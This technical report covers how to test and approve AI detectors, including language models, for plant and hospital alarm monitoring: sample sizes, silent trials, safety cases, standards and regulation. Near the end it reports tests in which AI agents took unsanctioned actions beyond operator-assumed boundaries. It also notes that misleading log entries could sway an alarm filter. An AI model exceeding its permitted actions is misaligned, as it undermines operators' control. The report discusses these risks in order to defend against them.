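| Detect an unusual pattern across sensors | A specialist trained on normal data | Write rival detectors offline |
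| Name a fault that has many past examples | A specialist trained on those examples | Offer a second opinion, if tests show that the pair beats the specialist |
| Judge a reading that depends on the patient's history | Fixed limits that staff always see | Find relevant facts and put the alarms in order |

Fixed rules provide some guarantees that a language model can't. An engineer can read a rule and work out every combination of readings that will trigger it and the longest time it can take. The rule will give the same output for the same readings until someone changes it. A trained specialist detector can also be repeatable if nobody retrains it, but its response to an unfamiliar fault is harder to predict.

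A rule can have these advantages and still perform badly. The adaptive rule compared with Sentinel was perfectly repeatable but missed 85 of 104 actionable readings. A fixed rule also fails if its sensor fails or if its author did not consider the danger.

A site can keep a good rule's guarantees by letting the rule raise an alarm regardless of the model's output, as long as any false alarms the model adds still fit within the alarm budget.

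## Deciding how much test evidence is enough

Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies, but another 24 emergencies might have given a different count. A site should work out beforehand how many cases it needs to support its claim. It should also check how many of its cases are independent, because many tests contain fewer independent cases than they appear to.

### How many deviations a claim needs

Suppose a detector misses a share m of deviations, and its result on one deviation does not affect its result on the next. The chance that it catches all n deviations in a test is then:

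(1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 10%, the detector has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 out of 29. A detector that bad would pass such a test less than once in 20 attempts, so a site that sees no misses in 29 deviations can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. For any other limit, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for n, rounding up:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m)

The last column of this table gives the number of deviations needed if the detector misses one of them:

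| Claim | Deviations needed with no misses | Deviations needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the first column is roughly 3 ÷ m. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same shortcut to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n.

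Each type of deviation with its own miss-rate limit needs its own test cases. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of five fault types, a site needs 1,495 deviations in total, even if the detector catches them all.

The smallest possible test also fails many good detectors. One that misses 5% of deviations meets a 10% limit, but has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A test of 200 deviations that allows up to 12 misses gives the same assurance, and this detector would pass it about 80% of the time. The site has to fix the number of deviations and the number of allowed misses in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the detector passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

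When a detector has already missed something, an exact interval shows which values of recall fit the result. For 23 out of 24, the lower end is 78.9%, the recall at which a detector would catch 23 or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 99.9%, the recall at which it would catch 23 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Sentinel's true miss rate for emergencies could therefore be anywhere from about one in a thousand to about one in five.

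The usual error bars, which add and subtract about two standard errors, fail on tests this small. For 23 out of 24 they run from 88% to an impossible 104%, and for 24 out of 24 they have zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small tests, in which 95% error bars of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is slightly narrower than the exact one and runs from 80% to 99.3% for 23 out of 24. Standard statistics software calculates both.

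### The same calculation for false alarms

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. Thirty days without a false alarm therefore support a rate below 3 ÷ 30, or one every ten days. To support a rate below one a month, the system would have to run for 90 days without a false alarm.

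This calculation weakens some of the results described earlier. The water-treatment system that combined a digital twin with a language model raised no false alarms in about 20 minutes of normal operation, which supports only the claim that the rate is below nine an hour. The single false alarm at the Swedish paper mill gives an estimated rate of one every two or three days for the whole machine, but the data also fit a rate of almost two a day.

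A system with some false alarms can still pass. If the limit is an average of two false alarms a day and the system raises 45 in a 30-day test, the site can be 95% confident that the average is below 1.93 a day. But this bound applies only to the operating conditions in the test, and the uncertainty is larger if false alarms come in clusters.

### Cases that count for less than they seem

A disturbance that produces 120 abnormal readings counts as one deviation, and repeated measurements of one patient are likewise not independent evidence. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery. In the final test, the model caught 73 of 75 positive scans (97%), but those scans came from only 28 patients. If the scans were independent, the exact interval would run from 91% to 99.7%.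 If both misses came from one patient and each patient counts once, the result is 27 out of 28, and the interval runs from 82% to 99.9%.

The simplest remedy is to count patients or faults instead of readings. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for related questions also gives error bars that are too narrow when the test is small. Injected faults can be related too, so testing on 299 copies of one drift in one day's recording of one pump gives little evidence about other pumps.

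Wrong labels distort test results most when deviations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hours contain a deviation, and reviewers wrongly mark 2% of the normal hours as deviations. The test set then has about 40 "deviations", half of them false, and a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 50%. Some labels also record a decision rather than a fact. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon. At least two people should label each case without seeing the model's answer, and the site should report how much the result changes if the disputed labels are reversed.

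A poor system can pass by luck if its developer tunes it on the test data. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 29 deviations, each prompt has a true miss rate of 10%, and the prompts' errors are independent. The chance that at least one prompt catches all 29 is 38%. The developer should choose the prompt on separate cases and run the final test once.

Public benchmarks have a further weakness because a language model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original solution or exact problem details for some tasks in that programming benchmark. The Tennessee Eastman simulator and the SWaT water-treatment data have also been public for years. A model that names a Tennessee Eastman fault correctly may have read a description of it, though nobody has shown how much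 this affects published scores.

A site's own unpublished recordings are the best protection against testing a model on data it was trained on. A site that has to use public data can rename the sensors, change the units and check whether the score falls. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on data their developers can't see, but its first three tasks involve images rather than telemetry.

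Test evidence also stops applying when the provider updates the model or, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes, when the prompt or the documents that the model consults change. If a site used 299 deviations to show a miss rate below 1% and then edits the prompt, retesting 50 of them with no misses supports only a rate below 5.8%. To restore the original claim, the site would have to retest all 299 with no misses, and the result would count only if nobody had used those cases to write the new prompt.

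### What carries over from a simulator to a plant

Many of the language-model tests in earlier sections used simulators, and Blakely's October 2026 study from Argonne National Laboratory in the US gives a reason to be cautious about the detection rates in those tests. None of the study's 11 detectors was a language model. The study capped false positives at 0.1% of normal readings on both the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and the real sodium facility.

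Blakely added the same seven disturbances to recordings from both, at four levels of severity scaled to each sensor's own range. At the mildest level, readings stay where they normally lie. At the second, they can go beyond past readings but stay within the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm has nothing to detect. The third level pushes readings towards the limits, and the fourth can push them past. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best statistical detector and the best neural detector flagged at the second level:

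| Disturbance | Statistical, simulator | Statistical, real facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
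| Small changes to settings | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the simulator results might have installed a neural detector to catch drift, but it would have flagged only a tenth of the disturbed readings at the real facility. The statistical detectors' performance generally dropped much less, but their detection of an oscillating flow fell from 100% in the simulator to 6% at the facility.

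The ranking of the detectors partly carried over from the simulator to the real facility. With false positives limited to 0.1%, the rank correlation between the two was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. About 22% of detector pairs swapped places. The evidence is weak because it comes from only ten detectors and seven disturbances, and the correlation at the second severity level alone could easily be due to chance. The order also changed more from one disturbance to another than from the simulator to the real facility, so the choice of test faults may matter as much as the choice of plant.

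The study can't show whether false-alarm rates carry over from the simulator to the real facility. Blakely set each detector's threshold separately on each process to meet the 0.1% limit, so nobody measured the false-alarm rate at the real facility with a threshold chosen on the simulator. One process is chemical and the other is a sodium loop, and some of the drop may come from that difference rather than from the simulation. The real facility also ran steadily almost all the time, with no start-ups or shutdowns in the record.

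A second study found a similar drop. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detectors, again without a language model. The average F1 was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and 0.532 on data from a small real distillation plant. The researchers give three reasons:

- Faults in the real plant developed gradually, while the simulator introduces them as sudden steps.
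- Automatic controllers compensated for the faults and partly hid them.
- The real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier.

In this study, the best neural detectors beat the simpler ones on the real data, whereas Blakely found the reverse. A site therefore can't rely on one study even to choose between broad types of detector.

No one knows how far a language model's results would fall from a simulator to a real plant. They might carry over better because a general model isn't fitted to one simulator's readings. But developers do tune prompts on simulators, and a language model would face the same noise and hidden faults in a real plant. Until someone tests the same system on both, simulator results are useful mainly for rejecting weak designs and choosing which ones to test further. A model that misses a drift in clean simulated data is unlikely to catch it in a noisy plant, but one that catches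 95% of simulated drifts could have almost any recall on real ones.

### From recorded data to live use

It makes sense to collect evidence in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest. The conditions below are for a plant with a maximum miss rate of 10% and a budget of two false alarms a day:

| Stage | Purpose | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Test the system on real noise and ordinary operation | 95% confidence that false alarms are below two a day, and an explanation for every past deviation it missed |
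| Injected faults | Measure recall and delay for each type and size of deviation | 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% for every type that matters, counting late alarms as misses |
| Simulator with operators | Find out whether people respond correctly and in time | Responses to every dangerous fault at least as good as without the model, and within the set limit when the model is wrong |
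| Silent trial | Run the complete system on live data, with its output hidden from staff | False alarms and delays still within their limits, and every failure handled safely |
| Limited live use | Find out whether the system improves what staff do | The planned period ends without meeting any condition for stopping |

A site without enough recordings could start with a public dataset such as *NoBOOM*, which includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. The site would still need recordings from its own equipment before moving on.

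### What a silent trial can and cannot show

*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs silent trials of AI for pathology, the study of tissue samples, with the AI system frozen throughout. The software can record accuracy, how many eligible cases the system found, how often it failed and how long each result took. If a provider changes a hosted language model during the trial, the site should treat the results before and after the change as separate trials.

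Kwong and colleagues' first silent trial shows why this stage is worth the effort. On past data, their kidney model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. On live patients it scored 0.50, no better than chance, because it flagged every scan. The live patients were younger than those in the training data, but adjusting for age hardly helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial on new data. A plant could have a similar problem if its archive stores rounded or averaged readings and its live feed does not.

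Silent trials can also reveal a flaw in the earlier tests. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running AI models in hospital records, gives the example of a test set that excludes patients because of facts nobody could have known when the model made its prediction. The live system has to handle those patients too.

Misses are hard to find in a silent trial. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored hours, the detector missed two deviations in the 942 hours when it raised no alarm. A reviewer who checked 100 of those hours at random would have about an 80% chance of finding neither. Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by starting from other signs of trouble, such as alarms from the existing system, maintenance work, unplanned treatment and incident reports, and checking whether the model raised an alarm in time.

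The number of deviations also limits what the trial can prove. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. If 3% of such patients deteriorated seriously, a monitor would have about 32 deviations to detect. Catching all of them would be just enough to support a claim that it misses fewer than 10%. Even with no misses, supporting a claim of 1% would take almost five years.

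A silent trial can't show whether the system helps anyone, because nobody acts on the output. Campanella and colleagues say their trial does not establish clinical effectiveness or safety. There is also no agreed way to run such a trial, according to the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so a site should write down its own measures and pass marks before starting.

The site then needs a limited live trial to find out whether staff respond better. It might begin with one unit or ward, keep all the existing alarms, and let the model only add alarms or change their order. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends setting stopping criteria before such a rollout. For example, the team could stop if staff handle any real alarm late because of the model, or if there are seven false alarms in a day. A system that averaged two false alarms a day would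 reach seven by chance only about once in 220 days, so the team would rarely stop a good system by mistake.

### Learning about events too rare to wait for

A refinery may run for decades without an overflow like the one at Buncefield. No silent trial will last that long, so most of the evidence about such events has to come from other sources.

Engineers can cause some faults on purpose. The researchers introduced certain faults under controlled conditions when they did not occur naturally in the small distillation plant. Operators of a full-size refinery can't overfill a petrol tank as a test, but they can freeze a level reading or close a valve during planned maintenance. Simulation can cover the more dangerous cases if engineers first check it against real operation. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large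 Hybrid Dataset*, matching simulated distillation runs to real ones.

Another option is to test the steps that lead to the accident. An overflow might require a stuck gauge, a wrong valve position and a missed alarm. Stuck gauges are much more common than overflows, so a company may have dozens on record. A model that handles each step well may still fail when they occur together, but failure on any one step is a clear warning.

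Companies can also pool their records. If ten similar plants each have one serious pump failure a year, they will collect 29 cases in about three years, whereas one plant would need 29 years. The pooled result applies to a particular plant only if its sensors and equipment resemble the others', so the companies should check whether the misses are concentrated at one site. Past accidents can also serve as test cases, but public reports on them may be in the language model's training data, so testers should at least change the names and numbers before replaying one.

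Evidence from several sources can support a stronger claim than the real cases alone, but the result depends on how much weight each source gets. Suppose a system has caught all of 20 real deviations and all of 100 simulated ones:

| Weight of a simulated case | Equivalent number of real cases | Miss rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13.9% |
| One-tenth of a real case | 30 | 9.5% |
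| The same as a real case | 120 | 2.5% |

After the Argonne results, full weight would be hard to defend. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that prior information is especially valuable when a test has recorded no events, and that ignoring it to be cautious can backfire. The team should choose the weight before seeing the results, give its reasons, and show how the claim changes with a lower weight.

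If there is still too little evidence, the site can rely less on the model and more on a better automatic trip, as in the petrol-tank example.

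## Making the safety case and running the system

Someone has to decide whether a model's test results, even good ones, justify putting it into service. A safety case explains that decision through a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It can be short, and weak steps are easier to find in a short argument.

### A safety case for one alarm filter

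Suppose a distillation unit in a refinery sends its operator 220 alarms a day, well above the guideline of 144. Engineers have already replaced faulty sensors and removed duplicate alarms. Of the remaining alarms, 20 a day are high priority and 200 are low priority, but only two of the 200 are real. The engineers want a language model to compare each low-priority alarm with recent readings and the maintenance log, then move those it judges false to a silent second list. If the model moved three-quarters of the false alarms, the operator would hear roughly 72 alarms a day.

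The case starts with a claim specific enough for a test to disprove. Here it has three parts:

- The filter will wrongly move fewer than 1% of real low-priority alarms.
- It will delay no alarm by more than ten seconds.
- It cannot affect a trip or a high-priority alarm.

The claim covers only this unit and the exact model, prompt and software that the site tested. The case then lists each hazard that the filter adds, with made-up results here:

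| Hazard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filter moves a real alarm | It moved none of 300 real alarms in a 150-day silent trial, and met the limit for every type of injected fault | The unit has never had some of the worst faults |
| Alarms wait for the model | In a replay of the worst flood on record, software released every unanswered alarm after ten seconds | A future flood could be larger |
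| The model or its data feed fails | Every alarm went to the main list in each forced failure | The operator would face 220 alarms a day until the repair |
| The model changes | It runs on the site's own server, and software checks its files against the approved version at every start | A new sensor or a new style of log entry could also change its answers |
| A log entry misleads the model | Real alarms stayed on the main list in tests with misleading notes | Testers cannot try every wording |
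| Operators trust the filter too much | In simulator sessions, they handled real alarms at least as well with it as without it | Habits may change after months of use |

The last column matters most to whoever approves the safety case, and the site needs to respond to each doubt listed there. It can address the third doubt by limiting how long the unit runs without the filter before a second operator comes in. It can't remove the first doubt, so it has to show that other protection would still work if the filter failed on an unfamiliar fault.

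The supplier and the project team should provide the evidence but not approve the case. Approval might need three signatures: the operations manager responsible for the unit, a process safety engineer who has checked the calculations, and a competent person from outside the project who has tried to find fault with the argument. IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in the process industries, requires at least one senior person from outside the design team to take part in assessing such systems. Operators should also comment on the case before anyone signs it. Approval could last six months, after which the site would review it using results from live operation.

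### Why trips and high-priority alarms should bypass the model

Letting trips and high-priority alarms bypass the model greatly reduces the harm a wrong decision can do. Suppose there are two real low-priority alarms a day, or 730 a year, and one in 100 of the deviations behind them would become serious if nobody acted. A high-priority alarm sounds when that happens. In this example, the operator fails to respond properly to one in ten of these high-priority alarms, and the automatic trip fails one time in 100.

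The second column of numbers shows what happens if high-priority alarms go through the filter as well. A model that has misjudged a deviation once may well do so again, so the calculation assumes that it also hides half of the high-priority alarms that follow its earlier mistakes:

| | High-priority alarms bypass the filter | High-priority alarms go through the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real low-priority alarms wrongly moved (1%) | 7.3 a year | 7.3 a year |
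| Deviations that become serious | 0.073 a year | 0.073 a year |
| Chance that the operator does not respond properly | 10% | 55% |
| Chance that the trip fails | 1% | 1% |
| Accidents | One in about 14,000 years | One in about 2,500 years |

If the site will accept one additional accident in 10,000 years, only the first design passes. The second would pass only if the filter wrongly moved no more than about 0.25% of real alarms. Showing this would take about 1,200 real alarms without an error, or 20 months of silent trial, compared with five months for the first design. The site would also have to justify assuming that the model hides only half of the later alarms, which would be difficult because the relevant cases are rare.

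The first design works only if the high-priority alarm and the trip do not depend on the sensor that misled the model, and if ordinary code sorts the alarms by priority. Engineers also have to check that the priorities are correct, because an important alarm mislabelled "low" will not bypass the filter.

### What functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed. The general standard for electrical and electronic equipment is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. A typical protective function consists of a sensor, a computer that runs the trip logic, and a valve. Engineers first work out how much risk it has to remove, which determines its safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that have to act no more than about once a year, the levels are:

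| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The extra layer in the petrol-tank example would need SIL 2, because it must fail on no more than 0.46% of demands. That limit covers the whole function, including the sensor and the valve, so the computer can account for only part of it.

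To qualify, a function must have a low failure rate and meet the standards' requirements for software development. Hardware fails partly at random as it wears out, and engineers can estimate how often, but a software error is present from the start and appears whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Engineers therefore have to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design to a test, and review every change. The site then has to test the function at set intervals and control any bypass during maintenance.

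The standards also require independence between layers. Under IEC 61511, an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard's requirements for protective systems can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk as a protective layer, however well it performs in tests.

### Why a general language model struggles to qualify

An engineer can trace the requirement "trip at 4.00 bar" to a line of code and to a test of that line. This isn't possible with a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, mostly on text unrelated to the plant, and no one can point to the ones that make it recognise a sticking valve. Testing can show how often the model succeeds on a sample of cases, but it can't replace this kind of tracing.

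Some other obstacles, such as inconsistent or slow answers, are easier to overcome. A site can make a local model's answers repeatable and limit how long it waits for them. However, a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a time limit prevents harm from a slow answer only if something else raises the alarm when time runs out.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers one narrow technique and predates modern language models, so it isn't a general ban on AI. But it shows how little help the standard offers a developer seeking approval for a language model.

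ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which are available, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A general language model that makes a safety decision arguably belongs in the third class, although this also depends on how narrow its task is.

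The report separately sorts uses of AI by their connection to the protective function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the protective function while it runs | A filter that can hide a safety alarm |
| B | Helps engineers develop the function | A model that drafts a trip rule |
| C | Outside the function but able to affect it | An explainer that might mislead the operator |
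| D | Outside the function and unable to affect it | A model that summarises last month's alarms from a copy of the data |

Huang and colleagues' robot-arm system is an example of level B. Their procedure stops if the model's interpretation of the standard does not meet the fault-tolerance requirements. But it checks those requirements using values the model itself extracted, so an engineer still has to read the standard.

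TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A successor in development, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the framework into requirements. If a supplier claims to comply with TS 22440, the site should ask which draft or edition the supplier used and who checked the claim.

### What changes when the model only advises

If the model moves from level A to level C, the site has to show that the existing protection works at least as well with the model present as it did before, even when the model is wrong. The site no longer has to show that the model works nearly every time a dangerous fault occurs.

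That is easier to show, but still requires evidence from the operator tests described earlier. A site also can't turn a filter into an adviser just by renaming it, because operators can't consider alarms that the filter has hidden. The filter on the distillation unit counts as level C only because the site claims no risk reduction from its low-priority alarms.

Network design is another reason to have the model advise operators rather than filter alarms. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. An explainer can follow this recommendation by showing its output on a separate screen, but a filter has to send its decisions back to the alarm display. A site that uses a filter therefore needs a narrow return path, on which ordinary code accepts only an alarm's number and the word "keep" or "move", and rejects any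 message about a high-priority alarm.

### Official guidance for industry

For most industrial sites, the most relevant official document on AI is the guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It advises against using language models for safety decisions. According to the guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically run close to the equipment, in controllers and supervisory systems, while language models typically run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. A language model that filters live alarms would be unusual by this description.

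The agencies also advise operators to decide in advance when a system should fall back to non-AI methods, and to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features. They suggest asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. Suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. These terms are easiest to obtain before the purchase.

The guidance is less helpful on performance limits. Its fictional example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, sets numerical targets for downtime (25% lower) and maintenance costs (15% lower), but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The only operational risk it names is replacing equipment too early, which omits failures the system doesn't predict. A site that copied this example would have no limit on missed failures. Elsewhere the agencies do tell operators to understand both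 kinds of error and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

They also point out that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. A supplier's certificate for secure software or good AI management is therefore no evidence that a monitor detects deviations.

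### Power grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the bulk power system. They require certified human operators in control rooms, so a model can advise an operator but can't replace one. NERC's recent work on AI has largely concerned cybersecurity. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) describes a project to compare NERC's CIP security standards with emerging risks, including AI and cloud services, and to recommend how to close any gaps.

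According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the current CIP standards largely reflect the technology of two decades ago, and NERC is considering moving from rules about specific hardware to rules about objectives. That change would give utilities more freedom to use cloud services and could affect whether they can use hosted models. Each utility would still have to set its own limit on how many overloaded lines a model may miss.

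Existing change controls can also miss changes involving AI. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives three examples: a supplier turns on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years ago, an employee connects an approved tool to a new source of data, or a model update alters the recommendation an operator sees. None of these necessarily produces a change request, and a model update may not even alter the configuration record that the CIP-010 standard requires.

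### What utilities do now

Most of the AI uses that utilities describe publicly are less directly involved in control-room operations than an alarm filter. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses it for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding possible equipment problems early. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) also lists demand forecasting and deciding which maintenance to do first, and reports that uneven outputs and poor audit trails are limiting wider use.

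Real-time advice to operators is the next step. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes how machine learning could give control-room staff recommendations at critical moments. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. These plans show interest in such tools, but neither is evidence that a language model can safely filter a control room's alarms.

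Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that on 17 September 2026 the state's regulator began examining the AI that electricity, gas and water companies already use. The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings about any company's system, although the headline calls it an audit. Utility Dive reports that the utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, which puts the deadline in mid-November if the period began on the date of the order. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI.

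The regulator's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittle performance. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This includes many specialist detectors, so a utility that listed only its chatbots would give an incomplete answer. A useful inventory would also state which alarms each monitor can affect and what happens when that monitor fails.

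### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A filter that could hide a dangerous-pressure alarm at a gas utility would probably qualify. An explainer is harder to classify, because a wrong explanation causes harm only if someone acts on it.

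The list of infrastructure does not include chemical plants as such. The same filter could therefore be high-risk at a waterworks but not at a refinery. At a refinery, its classification would depend on whether it was a safety component of a product covered by separate EU safety law. These products include medical devices, and AI in a device that needs outside assessment is generally high-risk.

Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and meet suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them and generally keep the logs for at least six months.

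The Act originally applied these duties to infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company should confirm which dates are in force before it relies on a delay. The dates make little difference to the engineering, since a site needs the same logs and test results to run the system safely.

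### US medical devices

US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but monitoring software rarely qualifies. To qualify, software must not analyse a signal or pattern from a monitoring device, which rules out a model that reads a continuous heart trace. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

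The second condition is hard to meet when decisions are urgent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has said in guidance that someone making a time-critical decision may not have time for an independent review. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, but a warning of imminent deterioration still fits the exemption poorly. Calling a model "advisory" therefore helps less in a US hospital than in a refinery. A hospital buying a sepsis or deterioration alarm should ask the supplier whether the FDA has authorised it for that use and, if not, which exemption applies and why.

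In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a specialist machine-learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis. Manufacturers can also ask the agency to approve a plan that describes each type of future change and how they will test it. Such a plan would be difficult to write for a hosted language model that its provider alters without notice.

### Keeping the approved version

The rules for running the system should protect the assumptions in its safety case. The first is that the system in use is the one the site approved. Its record should cover the model, the prompt, the thresholds, the documents it can search, the software that prepares the data, and the hardware and server settings. One named person should own that record. Each kind of change then needs its own retest:

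| Change | Retest before use |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or threshold | The full set of tests on unused cases, then a new silent trial |
| New hardware or server software | Replay of all stored cases, and the full tests if any decision on a real deviation changes |
| New sensor, alarm limit or equipment | Normal operation and injected faults for every alarm it affects |
| New source of documents or log entries | Tests for misses and false alarms, with and without the new source |
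| No known change | A few borderline cases every day, and a review of the whole case at the end of the approval period |

Urgent security updates need a separate rule, because delaying them for a full retest can also be dangerous. The site can install the update immediately and switch the filter off until the tests are complete.

### Finding the alarms it should have kept

Checking a random sample of the moved alarms finds misses slowly. The filter on the distillation unit moves about 149 alarms a day. If it wrongly moves 1% of real alarms, about one in 7,400 alarms on the second list is real. A reviewer who checked 20 a day would find a real one about once a year. If the filter wrongly moved ten times as many real alarms, the reviewer would still need about five weeks on average to find the first.

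Reviewers can find mistakes much faster by starting from other signs of trouble, as in a silent trial. Ordinary software can pick out every moved alarm that was followed by the reading reaching its high-priority limit, an operator adjusting the equipment, or a technician finding a fault. Reviewers should examine all of these cases without first seeing the model's reason for moving the alarm. Operators also need a button to mark an alarm on the second list as real. A smaller random sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal mistakes that left none of these signs.

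### Logs and permissions

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the model received and what people saw. For each alarm, the log should hold:

- the readings and their timestamps, exactly as the model received them
- any notes or manual passages that the software retrieved
- the full prompt, the model version and its settings
- the model's complete answer and the time it took
- what the surrounding software did with that answer
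- what the operator saw and did.

Wilden quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A filter like this one would need little storage to log that information. At 20 kilobytes per alarm, 200 alarms a day would take up about 1.5 gigabytes a year. The site should test the log by asking someone outside the team to use it to reconstruct what happened with an old alarm.

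It is harder to establish why a model gave an answer, because its written explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial control. Investigators can still learn which inputs mattered by changing one at a time and rerunning the same model version, which is another reason to keep that version. The agencies also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that nobody mistakes its actions for those of a person or an ordinary machine account.

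The model should have no permission to alter alarm limits, priorities or rules for silencing alarms. It can suggest a better limit, but an engineer should make the change through the plant's normal procedure. Access controls have to enforce this, because an instruction in the prompt may fail. Ampyx Cyber cites tests from 2026 in which AI agents went beyond the boundaries their operators had assumed. In one set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those agents were doing cybersecurity tasks with far more freedom than an alarm filter has, so the figure does not predict how often a filter would take such actions.

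### When to switch it off

The site should write down the conditions for switching the filter off before it goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. For the distillation unit, they could be:

- The filter affects a high-priority alarm or a trip in any way.
- A real alarm that it moved leads to a high-priority alarm or a trip.
- Reviewers find three wrongly moved alarms within 30 days.
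- It misses a known test deviation.
- More than 1% of its answers in a day arrive after the ten-second limit.
- Anyone finds a change that the site has not approved.

A filter that wrongly moved exactly 1% of real alarms would meet the third condition by chance in about 2.3% of 30-day periods. If its error rate rose to 10%, it would meet the condition in about 94% of periods, provided the reviewers found every mistake.

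The site also needs a condition for withdrawing a filter that is safe but no longer useful. If better maintenance cuts the original 220 alarms a day to 120, the operator can handle them all without the filter, and even a small risk from keeping it becomes hard to justify.

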